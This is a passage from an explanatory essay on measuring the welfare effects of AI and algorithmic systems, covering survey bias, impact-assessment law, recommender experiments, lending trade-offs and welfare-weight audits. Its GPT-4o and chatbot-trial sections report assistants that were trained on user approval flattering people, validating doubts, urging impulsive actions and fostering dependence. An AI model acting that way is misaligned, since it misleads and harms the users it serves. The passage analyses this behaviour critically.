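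Drop-out biases results when the people a system harms are the most likely to leave the study. Suppose 1,000 people use a system, and all of them start at 7 on a satisfaction scale. The system lowers 100 of them to 3, and 80 of those 100 leave the study. The average among all the original users is now 6.6, but the average among those who remain is about 6.9. The researchers would see a loss of about 0.1 points when the real loss was 0.4. They can try to follow up with the people who left, or report what the result would be if all of them had fared badly.

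A study of an AI system's effects can leave out some of the people affected. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) notes that AI systems can harm people who don't use them, just as pollution from making a product harms people who didn't buy it. A navigation app may save drivers time by sending them down a quiet street, but a survey of its users won't include the residents. A bank that surveys its borrowers will miss the applicants it refused. An institution should therefore sample from everyone its decisions could affect, which may mean using population records instead of a customer list.

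### Rare, severe harm

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on $n$ people and none of them suffers a certain severe harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean trial is the one that would produce no cases 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

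If a trial of *n* people finds no cases of a harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm's rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A trial of 30,000 people with no cases therefore can't exclude a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which would be 10,000 people among 100 million users. Lowering that limit to 1,000 people would take a trial of 300,000 people with no cases, and lowering it to 100 would take a trial of 3 million.

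In practice, detecting a severe harm usually takes an even larger trial, because most severe harms also happen without the system. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 attempts suicide during the trial period anyway, and the chatbot doubles that rate. With 30,000 people in each group, there would be about 3 attempts in the group without the chatbot and 6 in the group with it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the company would need about 235,000 people in each group.

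The rule also applies only to people like those in the trial, and only for as long as the trial lasts. If the company excludes people with a history of mental illness, or if the harm takes a year to develop, finding no harm in the trial is weak evidence that the system will be safe after release. The company can improve its chances of detecting harm by including people at higher risk, provided it can protect them. It can also record early warning signs that are more common than the harm itself, though these are proxies and may not track the harm.

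A company with 100 million users can't treat a trial that found no harm as proof that its system is safe. That doesn't mean the system is dangerous. An upper limit of 10,000 people harmed is consistent with no one being harmed, and the system may also prevent harms that are equally hard to detect.

### Monitoring, complaints and appeals

After release, a company can measure effects on far more people. It can start with 1% of users and expand only if nothing goes wrong, or keep a small random group on the old system for comparison. With 100 million users, a 1% group has a million people, enough to detect the doubling in the example. But people kept on the old system miss any benefit of the new one, and the company can measure only the harms it learns about. A suicide attempt, for example, may appear in hospital records, which a chatbot company normally can't access.

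Complaints can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to ask about. But they are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because people complain only if they notice the harm, connect it with the system, know whom to contact and think it worth the effort. If 10,000 people suffer a harm and 2% complain, the company gets 200 complaints. If a newspaper then reports the problem and the share rises to 10%, complaints rise to 1,000 with no change in the harm. A system's design can also keep the number of complaints low, as when Robodebt's letters left off a telephone number.

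Appeals provide better evidence because someone re-examines the case. Suppose a benefits system refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them appeal and 100 win. From the appeals alone, the agency knows only that at least 1% of refusals were wrong. It can't apply the 50% success rate to all refusals, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while some people with equally strong cases may be too ill or busy to do so.

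The agency could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of refusals. If staff re-examine 500 and find 30 mistakes, the error rate is about 6%, plus or minus roughly 2 percentage points. That suggests about 600 wrongful refusals in total, of which appeals corrected 100. The agency should also sample approvals, since people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour. If it learned only from appeals, it would tend to become more lenient whether or not it should.

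Patients who missed a place because of the hospital's cost-predicting model didn't know they had missed it, so they had no reason to complain or appeal. For harms like this, giving outsiders access to data probably matters more than improving the complaints form.

### Official duties to assess effects

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Article 27 requires them to describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

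The duty had not begun by December 2026. Legislators had amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026) gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027 and the deadline for comments on a draft questionnaire as 15 January 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

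Article 27 doesn't require a trial or any measure of welfare, and it doesn't tell organisations how to weigh one harm against another. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a non-binding method for EU-funded researchers that does address this. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

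Unlike WELLBYs, the rights method doesn't allow a serious loss of privacy to be offset by enough small gains in convenience. But if one design is better for privacy and another for equal treatment, the method's ratings alone won't show which to choose. The two methods reflect the disagreement between people who want to maximise total welfare and people who want to limit harm to each person.

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete and publish an *algorithmic impact assessment*. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, and their answers place it in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a final decision made by a human. The questionnaire can therefore change a system's design more directly than a purely descriptive one could. However, officials score their own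 projects, and good answers about safeguards can lower the score enough to move a system down a level.

IEEE 7010, which a professional association of engineers published in 2020, comes closest to measuring welfare. Stray describes it as a collection of existing indicators from bodies such as the OECD and the World Health Organization. It recommends that developers consult affected people, collect data on the indicators, improve the system and repeat. It is voluntary. Because its indicators are separate, it may not show whether the same people lose on several of them, a weakness that Adler and Decancq identified in such sets.

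There is little direct evidence that such assessments change what organisations build. The European duty is too new to judge, and a published Canadian form doesn't show what the department would have built without the assessment. The cases in earlier sections suggest that the power to act on a finding matters at least as much as the assessment. Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud model after a poor pilot, but the Australian government went ahead with Robodebt despite its lawyers' warning.

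## Whether clicks and approval show what is good for users

Surveys and trials are far too slow to guide each choice of what to show in a social media feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, who see an average of about 400 videos each per day. The app therefore makes some 160 billion choices a day, using a *recommender system*, software that picks and orders what each person sees. For each candidate video, the system predicts the user's behavior, such as how long they will watch and whether they will like or share it. It combines these predictions into a score and shows the videos that score highest.

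Engineers call this recorded behaviour *engagement*. Chat assistants collect similar data through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. Engagement and ratings are proxies for users' welfare, so a system that maximises them serves its users only if people click on and approve of what is good for them.

### Why behaviour might be a good guide

People usually know their own tastes better than a company does, and they have a reason to choose carefully because they live with the result. A company that overrode their choices would have to substitute its own idea of a good life. Behaviour is also easy to record, and it covers everyone who uses the service, including people who never answer surveys.

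Some of the best evidence for this view comes from shopping. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) used a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers a personalised ranking of products and others a single list of bestsellers. Customers with the personalised ranking searched more and bought more. The researchers estimated *consumer surplus*, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Someone who would pay $100 for a lamp and gets it for $70 has a surplus of $30. Personalisation raised consumer surplus substantially, even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), who summarise the study in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, report that the gains were uneven across customers.

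Consumer surplus alone can't settle the question, because researchers infer what people would pay from what they choose. If a customer buys a lamp on impulse and regrets it the next day, the estimate still counts the purchase as a gain. What customers do after living with a product is better evidence. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, the furniture retailer where Zuber works. Over two years, customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Customers who keep a product and buy again in the same category probably weren't tricked into the first purchase.

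Even if every click reflects a real preference, a system that follows clicks can leave customers worse off. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, modelled hotel bookings on Expedia. Better recommendations match travellers with hotels that suit them, but they also weaken price competition, since a hotel shown mainly to people who like it has less reason to keep its price low. With prices fixed, personalisation raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, about $0.9 billion in 2013. Once hotels adjusted their prices, Kaye found that their profits rose by 4.9%, bookings fell by 4.5%, and overall welfare fell. An experiment that gave only a few travellers better recommendations would not detect this loss, because hotels wouldn't change their prices for so few people.

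### Choosing what one wouldn't choose on reflection

Furniture is expensive and people think before they buy it. They give much less thought to the next video. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model a user who is drawn to some things more strongly than their value to the user would justify. Each item has a lasting value $u$, which the paper calls enrichment, and an instant appeal $v$, which it calls temptation. The user picks whatever has the highest

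$$\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight the user gives to lasting value at the moment of choice. Suppose Lena opens a video service late in the evening, and her $\lambda$ is 0.4:

| Option | Lasting value, $u$ | Instant appeal, $v$ | Choice score, $0.4u+0.6v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Prank clips | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
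| Going to sleep | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |

If the service offers Lena all three videos, she watches the prank clips and gets a lasting value of 2. A system that learns from her clicks will estimate that she likes prank clips best and show her more of them.

The obvious remedy is to recommend whatever has the most lasting value, but this can fail too. What Lena does depends on what she would do without the service:

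| The service shows | If she would otherwise scroll in another app | If she would otherwise sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All three videos | Watches prank clips (2) | Watches prank clips (2) |
| Only the documentary | Scrolls in the other app (1) | Sleeps (8) |
| Only the drama | Watches the drama (6) | Watches the drama (6) |

If she would otherwise use another app, the service does best by showing the drama, which is worth watching and tempting enough to keep her. It does best by showing something she won't watch, or nothing, if she would otherwise sleep. One of the paper's authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

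Anwar and colleagues prove that a service that knows all these values and how likely each alternative is should recommend whichever item leads the user to do what has the highest expected lasting value. A service that earns money from viewing has little reason to recommend that the user sleep instead. Uğurel and Yabe propose a similar rule for outings, where a disappointed user has also lost the time and money spent on the trip. Their system suggests a restaurant across town only if the visit will probably be worth that time and money, and otherwise it can make no suggestion.

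In practice, $u$ is hard to find out. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating takes more thought. If Lena's weight rises to 0.7 when she rates, she gives the documentary 6.9, the drama 6.3 and the prank clips 4.4, which is the right order. But if it rises only to 0.5, she gives the drama 6.5, the prank clips 6.0 and the documentary 5.5. Her ratings are then better evidence than her clicks, but they still put the prank clips above the documentary.

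A defender of clicks can object that the model assumes what it needs to show. It doesn't specify what makes something enriching, and Lena may rate the documentary highly because she wants to be someone who watches documentaries. On a hedonist theory of welfare, half an hour of laughing at prank clips might be the best use of her evening. The model was also tested only on simulated users and a set of film ratings, so it doesn't show how often temptation leads people to choose what is worse for them. It does show that a user who is tempted by prank clips and one who values them would make the same clicks, so a record of choices can't establish what is good for either.

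Immediate approval can also be misleading. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, and researchers used the votes to build three-post feeds for another 1,000 people. Feeds of posts approved by a person's own political side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than feeds built by any other method tested. People still rated these feeds as more "insightful", so they evidently couldn't tell which feed was informing them. However, the experiment tested three posts in one sitting rather than years on a platform, and accurate beliefs are only part of welfare.

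### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of alternative feeds on real platforms is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose measurement plan the last section described. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published the first results in March 2026. They recruited people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension intercepted each feed before it appeared and sent the posts to a server, which could reorder, remove or add some. The 9,386 people in the final sample took part for up to six months around the US presidential election of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

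- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that broke political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
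- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics.

These are the effects compared with the usual ranking. The survey results are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Ranker | Polarisation | Quality of experience | Well-being | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | +0.15 |
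| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 | +0.32* |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gap was about 40 points. The rankers narrowed it by 1.5 points, with people warming slightly to the other party and cooling slightly towards their own. That change is small, but it would undo about two and a half years of growth in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

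Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, where participants averaged about 3 minutes a day. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best available for business, let alone for society. But the combined figures for time need some caution. They are almost identical to the figures for the two bridging rankers alone, and a simple average of the five separate results for X is only about 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. The data therefore support the claim that some of these rankers increased use of X, but not that prosocial ranking in general does.

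Users also reported worse experiences, measured by combining four questions on whether they had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team didn't test the rankers enough on users beforehand, or that reading more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

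Time spent on X was a poor guide to how users felt about what they saw. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker increased time on X but made people's reported experience worse, and the Diverse Approval ranker reduced time on X with no detectable change in experience. Users reported liking the Add News ranker least, but it was one of the two that clearly reduced polarisation, so a platform that replaced clicks with satisfaction ratings might have rejected it.

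### What the null result on well-being shows

The combined effect on well-being, measured with the WHO-5 questions, was −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to +0.03). This estimate is fairly precise, so it counts against any claim that these changes to the feeds make the average desktop user noticeably happier or unhappier within a few months.

The study compared the usual ranking with a modified one, and everyone still had a feed, so it doesn't show that feeds have no effect on well-being. The modification was also limited, since participants spent only around 10 minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. By the final survey, they had used the new rankings for roughly three to four months. Only 3,739 people answered that survey. The researchers found no sign that any ranker had made people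 more likely to drop out, though they could check this only against characteristics they had recorded.

An average effect near zero could also hide gains for some people and losses for others. Separate estimates for Democrats, white participants and men showed no clear effect on well-being, but estimates for such broad groups could easily miss an effect on a small number of people, such as those with depression. An effect too small for the study to detect could still add up to a large loss across a whole platform.

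Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarisation if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising, and politicians and journalists would adapt what they write. The effects on well-being might also be larger, whether good or bad. An outside team can't easily test this. Stray's team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, whereas a platform can randomise its own users, including those on phones, at little extra cost.

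### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

The short-video app that Luo and colleagues studied ran an experiment on its users, with the stated aim of improving their well-being. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed. For a week in the spring of 2022, the app gave these videos a small bonus in its ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user might see in a day.

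The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group that could get the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, but Luo and colleagues estimate that the campaign nearly doubled late-night use among those who saw a reminder because of it. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the group as a whole.

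Their explanation is that the recommender learned from the reminders. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had almost no data that could correct the mistake. With the bonus, the app showed them a celebrity, they watched, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes. It kept that estimate after the campaign and the bonus ended, so the app went on choosing videos that these users found harder to stop watching.

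Several findings fit this account. People who never opened the app at night showed no change, and neither did the viewing of live broadcasts, which the ranking system doesn't control. The categories that gained most in the recommendations tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4%. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, which fits this account less well. Luo and colleagues also can't rule out that the reminders worked partly as advertisements, by making people fonder of the app.

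Whether the campaign harmed anyone depends on whether users' behaviour shows what is good for them. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between users and videos. Someone who trusts behaviour would say that the app had been failing these users and then served them better, while someone who accepts the temptation model would say that it learned what keeps people awake at 3 a.m. The researchers measured neither sleep nor well-being, so their data fit both descriptions. The experiment does show that a company can't judge a well-being feature by what it was meant to do, or by the first few days of results, if the feature feeds data to a system that still maximises engagement.

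### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

Developers can also train chat assistants on users' approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing users over being honest or useful to them. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

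OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a modest extra reward can do this. Suppose the main signal is 0.80 for an honest answer and 0.75 for a flattering one, and users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the honest answers and 80% of the flattering ones. If the developer adds the thumbs-up share multiplied by a weight $w$, the totals are $0.80+0.6w$ and $0.75+0.8w$, so the flattering answer scores higher when $w$ exceeds 0.25. The ratings can decide the result even when they are the smaller part of the reward, because the main signal is nearly the same for both answers.

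OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on approval too. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. The episode is strong evidence that approval can reward the wrong behaviour, although OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

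### Trials of chatbots

Experiments on users have since found the same gap between approval and benefit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A developer who looked only at ratings and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic version. However, the experiments measured people's intentions, not whether their relationships suffered.

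Longer trials have looked at well-being directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly varied whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. At the end, people who had chosen to use it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

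Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the temptation model in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly a model's replies encouraged a personal relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, yet became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health. If people can want a companion chatbot more while enjoying it less, more frequent use is weak evidence that it is good for them. These findings on companionship offer little evidence about people who use an assistant for practical tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

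### What developers say they optimise

Developers of assistants now mostly deny that they want to maximise engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are a better proxy for usefulness than minutes, because a person who gets a quick answer and comes back later counts as a success. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also wanted to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

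Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about our well-being is engaging. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This difference is close to the one between lasting value and instant appeal, and it is just as hard to observe in a usage log.

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. With *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of what people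 value.

Relying on users' instructions keeps much of the case for trusting their behaviour, because users still decide what is good for them. But an instruction is usually more deliberate than a click. If Lena tells an assistant in the afternoon to stop suggesting videos after midnight, she is giving more weight to lasting value than when she asks for one more at 1 a.m. The assistant then has to judge which of the two instructions better expresses what she values.

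A list of values also isn't an objective that training can maximise. The Model Spec describes the intended behaviour, but the rewards used in training determine much of the actual behaviour. GPT-4o became sycophantic even though OpenAI had already published guidance against sycophancy. Outsiders could judge the stated aims better if developers published how well their rewards predict later benefit. A developer could, for example, ask a random sample of users a week after a conversation whether the advice had helped, and compare their answers with the ratings they gave at the time. If flattering answers got more thumbs-up but users found them less helpful a week later, the developer would know how much to discount the immediate ratings.

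## What protecting individuals costs the aggregate goal

A company that learns its most profitable rule is bad for some people must then decide how much profit to give up to protect them. The profit lost by protecting them depends on who they are, how well the company can identify them, and how far it has already moved from the most profitable rule.

### A lender with two goals

Suppose a lender gives each applicant two scores: the profit it expects from the loan and the loan's effect on the applicant's welfare. Mo's scores are (5, 1), Nia's are (3, −4), Omar's are (−1, 6) and Pia's are (−3, 2). Nia would repay her loan but end up much worse off, while Omar would gain a lot from a loan that loses the lender a little money.

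If the lender puts a weight $\alpha$ on welfare and $1-\alpha$ on profit, its best rule is to accept everyone for whom

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{profit}+\alpha\cdot\text{welfare}\ge 0$$

| Weight on welfare | Accepted | Total profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (profit alone) | Mo, Nia | 8 | −3 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | Mo, Omar | 4 | 7 |
| 1 (welfare alone) | Mo, Omar, Pia | 1 | 9 |

Moving from profit alone to equal weights raises welfare by 10 units and lowers profit by 4. Moving on to welfare alone adds only 2 more units of welfare and lowers profit by another 3. The first gains in welfare reduce profit the least. At a welfare weight of 0.3, the lender accepts Mo, Nia and Omar, for a profit of 7 and a welfare of 3, which is 6 more units of welfare and only 1 less of profit than under profit alone.

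These policies lie on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other policy beats any of them on one total without doing worse on the other. Accepting all four applicants is off the frontier because it earns the same profit as accepting Mo and Omar (4) but produces less welfare (5 instead of 7).

The frontier is based on total profit and total welfare, so a policy that protects individuals can look inefficient. A lender that maximised profit but refused to harm anyone would accept only Mo, for a profit of 5 and a welfare of 1. Accepting Nia and Omar as well raises profit to 7 and welfare to 3, but leaves Nia 4 units worse off than if she had never applied. Someone who wants to limit individual harm therefore has a reason to prefer accepting only Mo, even though that policy is off the frontier.

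### Errors in the scores

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, studied what happens when a lender or platform has to predict both scores. If it applies the rule above to its predictions, its average shortfall from the best achievable value of the weighted goal is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathbb{E}\,|\text{error in profit}|+\alpha\cdot\mathbb{E}\,|\text{error in welfare}|$$

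An error changes a decision only if it moves the combined score across zero, so the resulting loss can't be larger than the error. With equal weights, Nia's true combined score is −0.5. If the lender estimates her welfare loss at 2 instead of 4, her score becomes +0.5 and she gets the loan. The error in her score is 1, and the resulting loss is 0.5.

Welfare is usually harder to predict than profit, so a lender that gives welfare more weight relies more on the less accurate of its two scores. Rolf and colleagues tested this with records of abalone, a shellfish. Meat and shell stood in for profit, and age stood in for welfare because harvesting older animals is more sustainable. Predictions trained on 33 examples still gave a useful range of trade-offs, but with 16 examples, putting any weight on the welfare score reduced total welfare. Profit and welfare were correlated in these data, so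 the profit score was probably the better guide to both. An institution in that position would help people more by measuring their welfare better than by giving a poor measure more weight.

Rolf and colleagues also estimated a frontier for 39,817 YouTube videos, using view counts as a proxy for profit and a low predicted chance of promoting a debunked conspiracy theory as a proxy for quality. Compared with the most-viewed selection, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. At a weight of 0.8 on quality, raising quality by a further 0.3% meant giving up 5.2% of engagement. The calculation holds each video's views fixed, so it doesn't show how viewers or video makers would respond to a different selection. Not promoting conspiracy theories is also only a small part of what makes a video good for someone.

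### When randomised decisions do better

Lenders and regulators often care about gaps between groups as well as totals. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) assign separate utilities to the decision maker, the people it decides about, and a social planner who judges how fairly utility is spread across groups. They propose that the parties look at the whole frontier of trade-offs before anyone sets a fairness rule, because the loss to the aggregate goal depends heavily on how fairness is defined.

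On German credit records, a planner could raise the worst-off group's utility while the lender kept about 98% of its maximum. Eliminating the gap between groups left the lender with less than 75%. Closing a gap can mean making the better-off group worse off, which raising the minimum never requires. Both figures depend on utilities the researchers assigned.

Gupta and colleagues also ask when a lender should randomise. An ordinary cutoff always approves an applicant just above it and always rejects one just below. Under their alternative, the chance of approval rises smoothly with the predicted chance of repayment, for instance from 27% when the predicted chance is 0.4 to 73% when it is 0.6.

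An invented example shows why choosing between cutoffs at random can help. One cutoff gives the lender 10 and two groups average utilities of 8 and 2. A second gives the lender 4 and both groups 4. A third, between those two, gives the lender 6 and the groups 7 and 2. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the first two cutoffs, it averages 7 and the groups average 6 and 3. The lender does better than under the third cutoff, and the gap between the groups is 3 instead of 5.

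Randomising helps only when the available cutoffs leave a hole of this kind. Gupta and colleagues show that for a planner who wants to close gaps, this happens when a repaid loan earns the lender much more than a default costs it. For a planner who wants to help the worst-off group, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. In their synthetic credit data, randomising gave no improvement when a default cost at least as much as a repaid loan earned, as is often the case in ordinary lending.

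The largest gains on the German records came from using a different randomised rule for each group, which may be illegal. Randomising also improves groups' averages by giving different answers to applicants with identical scores, so it is easier to defend to someone who judges a rule by applicants' expected outcomes than to someone who judges it by their actual outcomes.

### Reading the weights off an existing system

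An institution's decisions imply a weight on people's welfare, even though institutions rarely publish one. Suppose a law requires a lender to approve two groups at similar rates, and the lender responds by accepting members of one group down to a profit of −2 and members of the other only from +1. The lender is acting as if each approval were worth 2 more than its profit in the first group and 1 less in the second. Rolf and colleagues prove that fairness constraints of this kind are always equivalent to some set of welfare scores, positive for the disadvantaged group and negative for the other.

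Inferring weights from a ranking is harder, since a programme may rank people first either because it gives their welfare more weight or because they would gain more. If a programme ranks two households equally, although a grant would do 10 units of good in one and 6 in the other, it must be giving each unit in the second household about 1.7 times as much weight.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that from 1997 paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20. They worked in two steps:

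1. They estimated how much each kind of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. This was possible because the government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000.
2. They looked for the weights that best explained how the programme's poverty score ranked 7,767 households, given those gains.

In the second step, the value of paying household $i$ is

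$$w(x_i)\cdot\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij}+a\Big)$$

where $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's gain on outcome $j$, $b_j$ is the value the programme puts on that outcome, $a$ is the value of the payment whatever its effects, and $w(x_i)$ is the welfare weight. The results below are on a log scale, where 0 is neutral and 0.1 means roughly 10% more:

| Household characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight, 1999 | Implied welfare weight, 2003 | Weight residents wanted |
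|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each extra member | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

PROGRESA implicitly gave the welfare of indigenous households about 16% less weight than that of other households (95% confidence interval on the log scale −0.225 to −0.042), even though it ranked them well above similar households. Indigenous households gained so much more from the money that equal weights would have ranked them higher still. The government revised the score in 2003, and the new version implied slightly more weight on indigenous households' welfare than on others', close to what 429 Mexican residents said they wanted in a 2023 survey.

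The negative sign is less certain than the interval implies. The weight becomes positive if the analysis values consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or uses only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. In both cases the weight is still much smaller than the ranking indicates, so it is safer to conclude that the ranking greatly overstated any favouritism. The method also assumes that some details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much the household gains but not how much the programme values it. The weights describe the decisions rather than anyone's intentions, since officials in 1997 couldn't have known the effects that researchers estimated later.

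Favouring poorer, larger and less-educated households worsened the programme's overall results only slightly. The audit found that if the programme had weighted all households equally and paid the same number of them, typical consumption would have been about 1.6% higher, with the same school attendance and almost the same number of sick days. The choice of outcome had more effect on which households got priority. A programme that valued only school attendance, for example, would have put richer households ahead of poorer ones.

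*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that civil society groups could run such audits without officials' permission. These groups would need estimates of who benefits and by how much, which outsiders seldom have for a private company's system.

A language model that allocates resources also applies weights, even if nobody has chosen them. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 models distribute tasks across a simulated community. Most favoured total productivity, which led to severe inequality. Limits on answer length and attempts at social influence easily changed their allocations, so an audit of such a model may hold only for the wording the auditors used.

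### A personal agent for everyone

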